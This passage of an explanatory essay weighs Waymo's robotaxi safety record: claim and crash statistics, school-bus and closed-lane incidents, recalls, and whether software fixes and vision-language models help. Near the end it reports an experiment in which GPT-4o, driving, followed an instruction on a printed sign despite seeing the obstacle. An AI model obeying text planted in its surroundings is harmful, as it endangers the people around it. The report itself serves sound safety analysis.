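The researchers worked for Waymo, and the benchmark depends on such adjustments. Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for average human drivers, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. That average includes people in old cars without modern safety equipment, but the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with recent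 models with driver assistance.

Outside analysis is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, because there were many more cars.

Two gaps in the evidence matter more than who wrote the 2025 study. The study covered no freeway driving with passengers, so it gives no information about the closed lanes. There have also been too few deaths to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 170 million miles by spring 2026. At RAND's human death rate, that distance would produce about 1.9 deaths on average, with about a 16% chance of none, so even zero deaths would prove little. There is strong evidence, however, that Waymo's cars are in injury-causing crashes less often than human drivers.

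### How a good average and repeated failures fit together

A crash rate counts only collisions, so it leaves out the school-bus and closed-lane incidents behind the recalls, none of which caused one. It does include a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), and it is not yet clear that the car did anything wrong.

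Dangerous behavior barely changes a fleet's average crash rate if the situation that triggers it is rare. The 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove about 14 million miles, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one in 1,000 such passes injured a child, the expected number of injuries over those weeks would be 0.012, too small to notice in any crash rate. The useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on, but Waymo has not published it.

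Driverless cars also avoid many of the most common crashes human drivers cause, such as those from drunk driving, phone use and speeding. A large reduction in these crashes can easily outweigh a small increase in unusual ones. Similarly, the bird classifier was right about most birds even though it misclassified waterbirds on land.

Shared software adds a difficulty that the waterbirds example did not have. People misread construction sites more or less independently, so the next driver may get it right. Seven Waymos entered the same kind of closure on one day because they all ran the same program. Failures therefore cluster, and the number of incidents varies more than the simple formulas assume, so a month with few incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Shared software also lets the company send one good correction to every car within days, which is not possible with human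 drivers.

One can therefore consistently believe that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries and that California was right to take them off the freeways. The people exposed to the rare failures are not the same people who benefit from the lower average injury rate. A road worker standing behind cones, for example, gains little from a lower collision rate at city junctions.

### Do the fixes work?

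Restricting where the cars drive is the quickest remedy, and the only one that does not depend on the software handling the situation. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But a restriction works well only when its boundary is easy to draw, as it is for freeways but not for floods or traffic police, which can appear anywhere. Restrictions also deprive the developer of practice it needs. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which partly solves this problem, but a few test cars will encounter fewer closures than a whole fleet would.

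Software fixes have a poorer record. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, asks why they keep failing and whether Waymo's checks on them can be trusted. He wrote it after the June recall but before the closed-lane incidents of the autumn. His criticism seems justified for school buses and construction zones, where similar incidents followed a declared fix. One reason may be that rare failures are hard to test for. Showing with 95% confidence that a car drives past fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and Waymo installed its fix on the whole fleet in 12 days. The company may have tested the fix in many simulated or staged encounters, but how well these represent real streets depends on what their designers foresaw.

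More examples of a rare situation should help most when the car fails to recognise something, as with the ramp signs in Phoenix. The June update was meant to improve this kind of recognition, but new incidents followed just over three months after the cars returned. Those incidents are discouraging but not conclusive, since Waymo has not said whether the cars missed the autumn closures or saw them and misjudged them. For the flooded road, the developer needs examples of the right decision and some measure of when water is too deep to drive through. More pictures of water would have addressed the wrong part of the system.

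Vision-language models might do better in situations for which nobody collected examples in advance. They have learned from a large part of the web, which includes explanations of why police hold back traffic and why nobody should drive into moving water. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its driving model *Alpamayo-R1*, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only planned paths. Most of this evidence comes from recorded or simulated scenes. In December 2025, Waymo said that the system on which it builds its driving software includes a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. In 2026, Waymo's cars may have been using what that model had learned, but they still drove into water and closed lanes.

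Reasoning in words also has its own faults. It takes time, which matters at freeway speed, and the stated reasons need not determine what the car does. In experiments by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly described an obstacle but then followed the instruction on a printed sign and drove on. The safest use at present is probably as a second check that can slow or stop the car but cannot make it proceed. In Austin, the car had already stopped for the bus but started moving again because its human adviser gave a wrong answer.
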